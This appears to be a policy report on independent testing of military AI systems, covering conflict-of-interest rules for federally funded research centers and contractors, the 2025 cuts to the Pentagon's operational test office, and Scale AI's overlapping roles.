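In 2019 the Institute for Defense Analyses and RAND told GAO that they used automated tools to screen staff for conflicts of interest when hiring them and again at the start of each project. The institute checked for links between project staff, or members of their households, and companies in the project's field. It could grant a waiver if the person's financial interest in a single company was below $15,000, the Pentagon's threshold for disclosure. One RAND employee who inherited shares during a project sold them. RAND took another employee off a project because that employee's spouse did commercial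 work in the same area.

*235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* also bars the Pentagon from funding a center if one of its board members sits on the board of a profit-making defense contractor at the same time, unless the center has an approved conflict policy for its members. Because the rule allows dual roles under such a policy, its effectiveness depends on how good the policy is.

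A Pentagon review of the centers' agreements, contracts and internal policies found that some fell short of minimum requirements, according to the Department of Defense's *Conflict of Interest Policies and Procedures*, a memo that ordered sponsors to put revised rules in place. In 2019 GAO found that all five study centers had policies containing the main elements the department required. This is good evidence that safeguards existed, but GAO relied partly on the centers' own descriptions of how they used them and did not test whether the screening caught every conflict.

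### Dependence on the sponsor

The rules do much less to address a center's dependence on the Pentagon. Suppose a program office has promised to field the drone software by spring and pays a center to evaluate it. Even if none of the center's staff own shares in the vendor and the center has passed every conflict check, the program office can still ask only about open roads in daylight and leave out snow, forests and decoys. The center's report could then be accurate and still give commanders the wrong impression of the software.

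After the project, the office that commissioned it usually rates the center on qualities such as responsiveness, timeliness and value. These ratings go into a review that the sponsor uses to help decide whether to renew its agreement with the center. A program manager who learns that the software is not ready may sincerely think the study was poor value. The government may also control who sees the findings, since centers must protect secret, proprietary and other sensitive information.

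Pentagon officials told GAO that the primary sponsor's partial control over a center's business affairs can limit the risk of organizational conflicts. This is true of conflicts involving companies, but the same control creates a risk when the center evaluates the sponsor's own system.

The risk is greater when the part of the department paying for the analysis is a program office with a schedule to meet than when it is the independent test office, whose job is to find problems. A center's primary sponsor also matters. In 2022 an office under the under secretary for research and engineering was the primary sponsor of MITRE's defense center, the Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory. The Pentagon's AI office now reports to the same under secretary. If those centers assess the AI office's products, the evaluators and the people they are evaluating have a common superior.

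The centers do have some protection from customer pressure. The Institute for Defense Analyses had 303 defense projects in 2021, averaging about $577,000, so losing one unhappy customer would cost it about 0.3% of its Pentagon funding. Demand for the centers' work also far exceeds the staff years that Congress allows, which makes a lost project easier to replace. The agreement between the Pentagon and MIT Lincoln Laboratory promises the laboratory "maximum technical freedom" in designing and carrying out projects, though it promises project sponsors the same. Lincoln also earns no fee above its costs.

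A center with one main customer has less protection. GAO listed only Army organisations as defense customers of RAND's Arroyo Center. No center can easily replace its primary sponsor, which approves its projects and reviews the center before renewal. The department can also halt work between reviews, as it did in 2025 when it interrupted some of the Institute for Defense Analyses' testing work.

Sponsors rarely drop a center. RAND has run its Air Force center since the 1940s, and one of the justifications GAO read cited expertise gained over almost 70 years with the department. Long relationships give analysts the security to deliver bad news and a deep knowledge of how the military works. They can also lead to capture, where analysts come to see problems the way their sponsors do. Neither GAO audit examined whether sponsors had influenced findings, so the audits don't show which effect is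 stronger.

### The complaint from industry

Companies raise a different objection, that the centers take work businesses could do. In a 2019 letter to Senate appropriators, the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, accepted that the Pentagon needs the centers for basic research and as trusted advisers, but argued that they too often receive noncompetitive contracts for services that companies could provide as well or better for less money. Federal News Network, which obtained the letter, also reported a more serious accusation from John Weiler, head of the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, that MITRE had advised on programs and then won the technical work that followed.

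One of Weiler's examples was the Army's version of the Distributed Common Ground System, which is used to share intelligence. Weiler said that MITRE had supported both the engineering and the offices overseeing it, and had concluded in a study that no commercial product could meet the Army's needs. The software company Palantir then sued, and by Weiler's account proved that such products existed. But the court found only that the Army had not properly examined whether commercial products could meet its needs.

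MITRE replied that the Pentagon assigns its work through a strong governance process, which GAO had reviewed favourably, and that it tries to keep its work within the regulation and each center's mission. Other experts told Federal News Network that centers may not bid on work resulting from their research, but may advise the government and its contractors during that work. The ban on bidding addresses the charge of unfair bidding better than the concern about evaluation. A center that helped design a system and later advises the office judging it may be reviewing its own decisions, even if it never competed for a contract. The conflict-of-interest rules for commercial firms address the same problem.

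The trade association had an interest in the outcome, since its members would gain the work. Its claim about cost is also hard to check. The Pentagon's 2021 spending comes to about $350,000 per staff year at the Institute for Defense Analyses and $380,000 at MITRE, but these figures cover more than salaries. A fair comparison would need companies' full charges for similar work. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, an advisory panel of business leaders, thought companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from the centers. It still saw sound reasons to keep using the centers where conflicts of interest, confidential data or long experience mattered. All three can matter when evaluating a company's AI model.

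The argument returned in 2026 with a proposal to review whether military laboratories and research centers duplicate or compete with commercial work, reported in Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). A separate Pentagon review, completed that summer, found no case for merging or closing them. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* reports that the review attributed problems to the system around them, including how the department funds, measures and governs them. *OUSW(R&amp;E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&amp;D Reform* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the review also called for better communication among the military laboratories and the two kinds of research center.

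The Pentagon has limited room to expand the centers if it wants them to do much more AI testing. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the department from creating new ones. It also caps the staff years that existing centers may spend on defense work. The cap was 6,053 in fiscal year 2021, of which study centers could use 1,148. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* says that sponsors' annual requests far exceed the limit. Unless Congress raises the cap, each additional staff year on AI testing has to come from other work, such as satellites, radar or cybersecurity.

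## What happened when the Pentagon cut its independent testing office in 2025?

The independent test office had the authority to approve test plans and report to Congress, but research centers supplied much of its technical skill. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff and outside support. The aftermath is the closest thing to a test of what government staff and contracted experts each contribute, though an imperfect one because the Pentagon cut both groups at once.

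### Why Congress created the office

Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), attributes the decision to the malfunction of M16 rifles in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's embarrassingly bad test results. In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, which shows how well equipment and crews survive enemy weapons. It did so after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

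After the service test agencies run the tests and write the first evaluations, the office writes its own assessment, which may disagree with theirs. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said it checks that a test is well designed, that the testers follow the design, and that the data support their conclusions.

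The testing office is independent because it reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so a critical finding does not have to pass through the service that wants the weapon. A major program cannot enter full production until the office has reported on its operational tests. A critical report does not by itself stop production, although CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* calls this step a signoff.

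Much of the office's influence therefore depends on who reads its reports. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the press picks up the annual report and Congress pays attention to it. He doubted that the Air Force's own test center had the same power to get a fault fixed.

### What the memo ordered

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo Hegseth signed on 27 May, ordered the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. It left 30 civilian posts and 15 service members, with no more than one senior executive. Some news reports gave a total of 46 because they counted the executive separately. All the existing senior executives went on leave, and Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, became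 acting head.

The memo gave contracting officers seven days to end all contractor support. After a 60-day "acclimation period," the office could ask for contractors again, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

Hegseth said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year but gave no breakdown. That is about 80% of the office's budget, which CBS News reported as roughly $377 million. Civilian pay can explain only a small part of the savings, since 96 lost posts would total $24 million a year even at $250,000 each. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the order also removed 100 to 200 contract staff. At $380,000 each, the rate implied by the Pentagon's 2021 spending at MITRE, 200 of them would cost $76 million a year.

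Together these generous estimates come to $100 million, a third of the claimed savings. The rest would have to come from other contracts and activities, which the memo did not identify. More than a year later, two members of Congress were still asking who had produced the savings estimate.

### How large the cut was

Accounts of the office's size before the cut differ because they count different things. The most common figure, 94 people (82 civilians and 12 service members), comes from a defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). CBS News put the civilian staff at 118. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes a GAO review published that June, gives 126 authorised civilian posts, but the posts GAO lists by area for May 2025 total only 89.

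| Civilian figure before the cut | What it counts | Reduction to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised posts | 76% |
| 118 | Civilian employees, as reported in June 2025 | 75% |
| 89 | Posts that GAO lists by area | 66% |
| 82 | Civilian staff, according to a defense official | 63% |

Vacancies probably explain much of the gap between 126 authorised posts and 82 people. The figure of 89 is harder to explain, because GAO labels those posts as authorised too. GAO's list omits a directorate on emerging technologies that the reorganisation abolished, which may account for some of the 37-post difference between 126 and 89. On any of these counts, the office lost a larger share of its civilians than the widely reported cut of "more than 50%" suggests, because that percentage also covers service members, whose allotted number rose from 12 to 15.

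The office later regained 15 civilian posts, bringing its total to 45 by September 2025, and the total was the same in January 2026. Ten of the regained posts went to space and cyber. The cyber program had nine of its former ten posts, while land warfare had only five of its former 19.

### What happened to oversight

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. It examined staffing data and documents and interviewed officials, including the action officers who follow individual weapons programs. These officers had a stake in the findings because they had lost colleagues and taken on their work, but they were also best placed to know what they could no longer do.

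The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. According to Defense News, GAO found that some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed its oversight. That last group is the most likely to reflect a staff shortage, but published accounts don't give its size.

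Much of the reduction came in a single step in August 2025. By POGO's count, which is narrower than GAO's, the number of programs whose operational testing the office would oversee fell from 251 to 152. The Army's new standard rifle was among those dropped. The *Follow Up Letter to the Department of Defense on Weapons Testing* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists others, including a long-range assault aircraft and several missile-warning programs. According to the letter, the Pentagon had told Warren only two days earlier that the list contained 251 programs.

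In February 2026, the office's oversight list also included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips some of the usual purchasing steps. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this oversight. Action officers feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Without a figure from before the cuts, it is unclear how much the cuts reduced this coverage. Part of the problem predates them, because the law that defines the office's duties does not explicitly mention fast-track programs.

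Action officers told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare, which involves jamming or deceiving radars and radios, as one of the gaps in expertise. An officer who knows armoured vehicles may not notice that a test plan for a radar jammer leaves out the kind of signal most likely to defeat the jammer.

The office also lost senior posts. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to two-star generals. Action officers at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service scale, took over those roles alongside their existing work. According to GAO, quoted in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), the former deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. Their rank had also influenced how relevant the services thought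 the office was. The new director told GAO that he was working to make the deputy roles supervisory, still at GS-15.

### The data that the office did not hold

The clearest effect of losing contractors was that action officers could not use the Pentagon's central store of raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the research center that had long supported the office, managed the store until work on its contract stopped. Some of the officers were trying to take over programs from colleagues who had just left and needed the records to catch up.

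The officers still had their legal authority during those two months, but they could not see much of the evidence they were supposed to judge. This happened because of where the Pentagon kept its data, not because the officers lacked skill. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

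The cut also affected the institute. In June 2025 its president, the retired Air Force general Norton Schwartz, told staff in a letter obtained by CBS News that the Pentagon had ended all the institute's tasks for the test office and that the institute could not keep its current staffing levels. Having many separate projects gave the institute little protection when the entire office stopped buying its work. Analysts who leave after such a cut may not be available when the office wants them back.

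These events suggest what each group had contributed. Access to the data was interrupted for about two months, but officers were still reporting gaps in expertise during GAO's 2026 review. Regaining the data did not replace the government specialists who knew particular kinds of weapons, and outside analysts lacked the rank that had helped the office deal with the military services.

GAO concluded that the loss of staff and expertise had increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a fielded system that had failed because of the cuts. This is only weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because weapons often take years to go from testing to combat, and an office with fewer specialists is less likely to find their faults.

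### Did the cuts remove the authors of the AI testing rules?

The reorganisation abolished two directorates, one for space, missile defence and networked systems, and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The second had a central part in the office's work on AI, but the public record does not show that it wrote the Department of Defense's AI testing manual, *DoDM 5000.101* (December 2024). The manual names the whole office as its source, and Douglas Schmidt, then the director, approved it.

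*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) describes a project that the directorate sponsored and seven research organisations carried out. The researchers advised the office on its new testing policy and reviewed and edited six policy documents. The AI manual, which came out three months after the report, was probably one of the six. The researchers also developed best practices for testing machine learning and built a tool that helps testers choose test sets covering a specified range of conditions. For the drone software, such a tool could show that the test footage contained plenty of desert but no snow.

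The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) had a group with the same name as the directorate. IDA's *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies* describes how the group developed methods and guidance for testing AI and autonomous systems, trained testers, and offered to help individual programs apply new methods. So government staff set the direction and approved the rules, while universities and a research center did much of the technical work behind them. The cuts removed the directorate that had commissioned the research and, at least for a time, the support IDA provided.

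The memo did not withdraw the manual on how the services should test AI. But the manual lacked procedures for generative AI, and somebody still has to develop them. Methods research is especially likely to be cut when an office must drop everything the law does not require, because the statute is about assessing weapons. Zacharias acknowledged that the office had taken on many "unstated functions", including outreach on new testing technologies, and said the services did not have the staff to do this themselves.

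### The case for a smaller office

The Pentagon argued that the office had duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons. It said a smaller office would return to the oversight role that Congress intended and trust the services more. Hegseth made the broader argument in November 2025, when he announced changes to the whole purchasing system. He said the department would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that troops may be in more danger if they wait years for a new weapon than if they receive one with some faults.

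Some experienced outsiders accepted part of the case for the cuts. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary who had also run Pentagon acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but burdensome, and that reducing its scope, which had grown over the years, might make sense. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, a former senior defense official thought the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services would keep testing it. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards, which the memo did not order.

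The critics answer that the duplication has a purpose. A service that has promised a weapon by a certain date has a reason to interpret its own test results generously, and a second review is useful only if the reviewers don't share that reason. LaPlante said program managers and builders might not admit that a test had been inadequate. The former official's point about safety also leaves out much of the office's work, which includes testing whether systems are effective. A drone's detector that misses half the trucks in a forest may be safe for its operators but too unreliable to use.

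Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, expected automated tools to make testing faster but warned that the Pentagon was cutting human testers before those tools had become reliable. Both had directed the office, so they were defending an institution they had helped to build. They also thought less testing could delay the use of new technology, because commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they do not know. This seems plausible for AI, whose wrong answers can sound certain, but they offered no measurements of how much testing affects commanders' trust.

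Critics also questioned the motive for the cuts, which removed most of the office's staff. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reported that the Pentagon made the cuts at least partly because the office planned to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system. Congress had created the office to do this kind of oversight. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the memo gave efficiency as the only reason.

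Kendall's point about scope is the strongest part of the case for the cuts. A careful review might well have found reports, meetings or approvals that delayed programs without improving them. But the Pentagon has not published the internal review that the memo cites, so outsiders can't check what it found. Duplication also doesn't easily justify the department's decision to end every support contract within a week, which interrupted access to data that the office needed for its legal duties.

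### How Congress responded

Members of both parties doubted the cuts. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, questioned whether they were wise and said they would amount to reversing congressional policy. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 then required the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. It also called for resources for contracts with federally funded research centers, so Congress supported both government staff and outside experts.

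The requirement leaves room to argue about how much money is enough. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, told Hegseth in August 2026 that GAO's findings showed the Pentagon was not meeting the requirement. Congress had also required the office to report, within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act passing, on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not submitted that report by May 2026, and in June it was still analysing its workforce and workload.

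GAO made no formal recommendations, but it raised several further changes for Congress to consider, including explicitly requiring some oversight of fast-track and classified programs and looking at whether the director has enough control over staffing and the rank of the office's leaders. These changes would address weaknesses that more money alone might not fix.

### The missing annual reports

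The office (DOT&E) still produced an annual report for 2025 with its smaller staff, according to its website. Robert Behler, who directed the office during the first Trump administration, had doubted that 30 people could manage all its duties, especially the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024.

On 30 July 2026, the testing office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO. Opening the link to its current oversight list now requires a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to service members, government staff and some contractors. OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026) names Amy Henninger, whom the administration had nominated as director in 2025, as the leader of the removal.

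A defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since many harmless facts can reveal something sensitive when combined, and AI makes combining them much faster. But removing the reports does little to protect them, because anyone could have copied them over many years. On 17 August, POGO found that anyone with the address could still open the files on the Pentagon's website, and it posted links to them. Withholding future reports would protect more information but would also reduce public scrutiny more.

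Restricting access to the annual report may also be illegal. POGO points to one law that requires an unclassified version with no limits on its distribution, and another that requires the Pentagon to post the reports it must send to Congress on a public website. Earlier leaders had also restricted access. A Pentagon spokeswoman once told the Center for Public Integrity that the office had stopped posting the report online after 2001, although people could still get printed copies. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the public version for 2021 left out performance data on more than 20 programs.

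Congress still has a legal right to the reports, so their removal hurts journalists, researchers and voters more. The annual reports were one of their few sources of independent judgment on particular weapons. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to explain by 26 August what analysis had led to their removal.

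## What work do commercial testing contractors do, and what conflicts arise?

Commercial firms can do most of the testing work that research centers do, and they can also compete to build and sell systems to the Pentagon. That gives them practical experience but can give them a stake in a test's result. The government's conflict-of-interest rules limit which jobs one company can combine.

### Staffing, building and judging

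Some firms supply staff to a government test office. These staff draft test plans, analyse data and manage projects, while a government official makes the decisions. For the drone software, a contractor might draft the flight-trial plan, and an official would approve or reject it.

Other firms produce testing tools, including labelled footage, test harnesses (software that feeds cases to a model and records its answers) and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method). A firm that builds a benchmark doesn't have to decide whether any product is good enough, but its choices affect every product tested on it. For example, if most of the footage shows desert roads, a detector trained on desert footage has an advantage.

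A firm may also evaluate a system by running the test and reporting whether the system does what its users need. Government officials still decide whether to field it, but they may have to rely mostly on the firm's report if only the firm understands the results.

### The 2022 agreements with 79 firms

The Pentagon tried to make this work easier to buy through blanket purchase agreements, which fix terms in advance so that government offices can order quickly, without committing anyone to buy. *Test and Evaluation Services*, a one-page guide from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), divides the work into test tools and testing services that range from checking an algorithm to full operational testing.

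The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the AI office's predecessor, asked for offers in February 2021 and expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements that July, according to GovCon Wire's *DOD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP* (2021). The awards came about half a year late and went to many more firms than expected. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* (2022) reports that companies began announcing their awards in January 2022 and that the center confirmed them on 10 February. The center counted 44 small businesses and 35 large ones.

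Reports of the agreements' value differ on what a $15 million limit applies to. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gave a ceiling of more than $249 million for all the agreements together. The center said each award could be worth up to $15 million, but 79 awards of that size would total almost $1.2 billion, nearly five times the ceiling. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021), a summary of the request for offers, applies the limit to individual orders instead.

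The $249 million was a limit shared by 79 firms, none of which could count on receiving any of it. Some headlines nevertheless credited single companies with the full amount, including GovCon Wire's *Scale AI Awarded $249M DOD BPA to Serve as Government-Wide AI Partner* (2022). Octo, another of the firms, described the deal as a multi-award agreement on which it had won "a spot".

Any federal contracting officer can place an order without paying a fee, according to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*. Agencies can buy existing test tools, pay for new ones, or have a firm use its tools to test a model. The announcements don't list what agencies actually ordered, so it is unclear how much they spent or how much of that went to evaluating systems.

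It is also unclear what will replace the agreements. The five-year ordering period should last until about the start of 2027. *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement*, a listing by the federal contract tracking company Sweetspot, shows the agreements as active, although it dates the first awards to 2024. The Pentagon may not have needed a replacement yet, though the government began looking for an AI evaluation platform in 2026.

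Sweetspot's list of firms includes Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and a Boeing subsidiary, all of which build weapons or other military equipment or have a parent company that does. The Pentagon therefore can't assume that the companies that test are separate from the companies that build, and officials have to check each order for conflicts. A firm's presence on the list does not mean that it tested its own product.

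### Three classes of conflict

Contract lawyers divide organizational conflicts of interest into three classes. In a notice proposing new rules, the Department of Defense traced these classes to *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 decision in a contract dispute. The main federal rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest*, cover all three classes without naming them.

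**Biased ground rules** arise when a firm helps write the requirements for a purchase and could then win the contract. A company that sells vehicle detectors might set the required accuracy for small vehicles at the level its own product reaches. In a similar example from the regulation, a company writes the performance criteria for an information technology purchase, and the agency should exclude it from the first hardware purchase that follows. The regulation exempts firms that develop a system, because they inevitably know more about it than their rivals.

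**Impaired objectivity** means that a firm's other interests could affect its judgment. A company has a reason to favor its own product and to be unfair to a competitor's. The regulation forbids hiring a contractor to evaluate its own or a competitor's offers to the government unless there are "proper safeguards to ensure objectivity".

**Unequal access to information** arises when a firm gains an unfair advantage over competitors from information it learns through government work. A tester may see another company's training data or a list of the cases its model gets wrong. The regulation requires contractors who advise the government to sign agreements with the companies whose secrets they see, promising to protect the information and use it only for the job.

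In AI testing, the test questions are also valuable information, because a developer can use them to raise its model's score. Suppose a language model would normally answer 70% of a 1,000-question test correctly. Its developer obtains 200 of the questions and trains the model until it gets all of them right. The model still answers 560 of the other 800 correctly, so its score rises to 76% even though it has not improved at anything else.

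### What the remedies can fix

Contracting officers are supposed to identify conflicts early and deal with serious ones before awarding a contract. The surest remedy is to avoid the conflict, usually by barring the firm from related work for a fixed period. The bar might last until the government awards the first production contract, or for the life of the system.

A firewall separates the employees who do the testing from those who build or sell products, and keeps their files apart. It helps with conflicts over information, because sales staff can't use test questions they haven't seen. It does much less to prevent impaired objectivity, because testers who never speak to the sales staff still know which result would help their employer.

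When a firm discloses a conflict, officials can choose another firm or check the work more closely, but the firm's incentives don't change. An agency head, or a senior official acting for the head, can waive a conflict-of-interest rule in writing if applying it would not be in the government's interest, but a waiver also leaves the conflict in place.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* sets a stricter rule for the largest weapons programs. If a firm's contract covers technical support such as writing test requirements or evaluating test data, neither the firm nor its affiliates may have a major part in building the same weapon. Officials can't waive this rule, but the head of the contracting office can make an exception if the department needs the firm's expertise and the firm can give unbiased advice. That exception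 could matter a great deal in AI because the firms with the most expertise often build the models.

### Rules under revision

The government has been rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation since 2025. The conflict-of-interest rules are still in subpart 9.5 for now, and the Pentagon's supplement to them is in subpart 209.5. Since 17 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used interim versions of both parts.

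A separate, more extensive proposal, the Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), would have defined the three classes in the regulation. It would also have required firms to disclose unequal access to information before making an offer and to confirm that nobody had breached their firewalls, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Finally Notices Contractors Might Have Conflicts of Interest*.

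Other parts of the proposal favoured contractors. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* explains that it would have let officials accept the risk of impaired objectivity when only the government stood to lose. *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes a warning against disqualifying firms on "mere innuendo and supposition". That standard is fair to companies but hard to apply to AI testing, where a biased choice of test cases may leave no obvious evidence.

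The interim rules did not adopt the proposal. The Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) leaves its contents to "subsequent policy". On 18 September 2026 the government formally proposed a permanent version of the part that contains the conflict rules. Comments were due by 19 October, but the government gave no date for a final rule, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

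### The law on impartial operational testing

Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which was section 2399 until 2022, gives operational testing extra protection. In a major program, the builder's employees may not help conduct the operational test that the law requires before full production. The law exempts work that the Pentagon expects those employees to do when the system is used in combat. This exemption could be significant for AI if a developer's engineers will run or maintain the model during operations.

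The law also bars the director of the independent test office from hiring a firm to advise on testing a system if the firm helped develop, produce or test that system for a military service, a defense agency or another contractor. The director can waive this ban after deciding in writing that the firm will be impartial, and the Pentagon's Inspector General must review every waiver.

A third provision bars a contractor that helped develop, produce or test a system from helping to set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating results in operational testing. Firms whose only role was testing for the federal government are exempt. For example, a company that trained the drone software could not help set the operational pass mark, but a company that had only tested it for the Army could.

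A newer law may weaken the ban on the builder's staff. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces a provision of the December 2025 defense act that creates an alternative testing route for software and related hardware programs that began on or after 18 December 2025, and for others that the Secretary of Defense selects. These programs do not have to hold the initial operational test that section 4171 requires. The ban applies to that test, so it may not restrict programs that skip it. The limit on the director's advisers is not tied to the test and should still apply.

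The new route lets testers use data from companies' own development and testing, with a process for checking it independently "if needed". The government must own all raw test data, and the director must have unrestricted access to what the services hold. These protections are useful, but someone in government has to know enough to recognise when a company's data needs checking.

### Scale AI

Scale AI, a San Francisco company known for labelling training data, has had several roles that could conflict. In February 2024, the Pentagon's AI office hired it for one year to develop methods for testing large language models. Demarest (2024) reported that Scale would produce benchmarks and that the announcement gave no dollar value.

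DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path* describes Scale's plan to work with Pentagon insiders to write questions and good answers on military subjects, which several layers of reviewers would check. Evaluators would then score existing models on these withheld questions and write short documents on what each model was suited to. The work was mainly building tools, but the scores were meant to help identify models ready for military use.

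In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a system to help commanders plan operations. Scale would supply both test and evaluation tools and agentic applications, which are programs that use AI to carry out tasks in several steps (Smith, 2025, *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use*). Microsoft would provide language models and the defense company Anduril a software platform. Meta, which develops its own language models, became a part-owner of Scale in June 2025, after both awards.

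These facts show that Scale had overlapping roles, but not that it biased a test. There was a risk of biased ground rules because Scale helped define what a good military language model was before it won work on a system that uses such models. It could have designed benchmarks that suited products it hoped to sell. But the accounts of the Thunderforge award do not suggest that officials used Scale's benchmarks to choose the winner, and a benchmark for language models is much less specific than the requirements for a planning system.

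The most direct risk of impaired objectivity is in Thunderforge, because Scale supplies both the applications and some of the means of testing them. Builders normally test their own products first, as Maven's vendors did, so this arrangement is ordinary if the government then runs its own tests. It would be a serious problem if officials relied on Scale's tests to decide whether Scale's applications were ready. Smith does not say who would make that decision.

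Meta's stake raises a different concern about objectivity, because if Scale now evaluated language models for the Pentagon, it could gain by favouring Meta's models or being harsh on their rivals. Whether the rules would treat Meta's products as Scale's own may depend on how much control the stake gives Meta. Business partnerships could also create bias. In 2024 DefenseScoop listed Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among Scale's partners, so Scale already had business reasons to care how their models performed.

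The withheld questions, and any private data that developers gave Scale for testing, could create unequal access to information. If an employee passed the questions to a developer, that developer's scores would be misleading. A firewall could reduce this risk, and the government could reduce it further by withholding some questions from all contractors. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone at Scale shared test material with Meta or another developer.

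The published safeguards mostly concern quality. Pentagon insiders and layers of reviewers could catch bad questions, and might notice a question set that favoured one company. DefenseScoop, Demarest and Smith do not mention a firewall, a limit on Scale's later work or a waiver. That is weak evidence that there were none, since contracts can include such terms unannounced. The Defense Innovation Unit usually buys through agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the regulation's conflict rules may not have applied to Thunderforge.

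### The case for contractors

Despite these risks, the Pentagon has good reasons to hire testing firms. It has few AI testers of its own, and a company can assign machine learning engineers to a three-month test and then move them to another customer. A government office would have to recruit those engineers and find them other work when the test ended.

Contractors can also start quickly. According to the AI office's guide, an order under the 2022 agreements should take less than 90 days from start to finish. That is fast for government purchasing but slow for models that are replaced every month, so offices would get more from standing orders that cover each new version than from separate orders for each test.

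With many firms available, the government can compare them. Two testers may disagree about the same model because one missed something, which the government would not learn from a single supplier. According to HigherGov's summary, the 2022 arrangement also had procedures for adding and removing firms based on their performance.

Competition helps only if the buyer rewards testers for finding faults. As with research centers, a program office with a deadline may not. Researchers have studied this danger in experiments with paid auditors. Section 4171 does not remove the pressure, because it requires programs to pay for their own operational tests. Even if the program pays, it would be better for an office with no stake in the schedule to select the tester and judge its work.

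The contractors' greatest advantage may be that they work for many clients. A firm that tests vision software for carmakers, hospitals and the Army may see the same failure in all three clients' systems and know to look for it in others. Scale's partners in 2024 included General Motors and the Toyota Research Institute as well as AI developers. A ban on testers with any commercial interest in AI would exclude many of the people with this experience.

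Because of this trade-off, officials following the Pentagon's rules for major programs are supposed to resolve conflicts without needlessly shrinking the pool of firms. A narrower restriction would keep most of the benefit. One company could build the test harness for the drone software and another could judge the results, as long as neither had a stake in the detector and the government kept its own withheld footage.

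## What do AI developers know about their models that the military cannot check?

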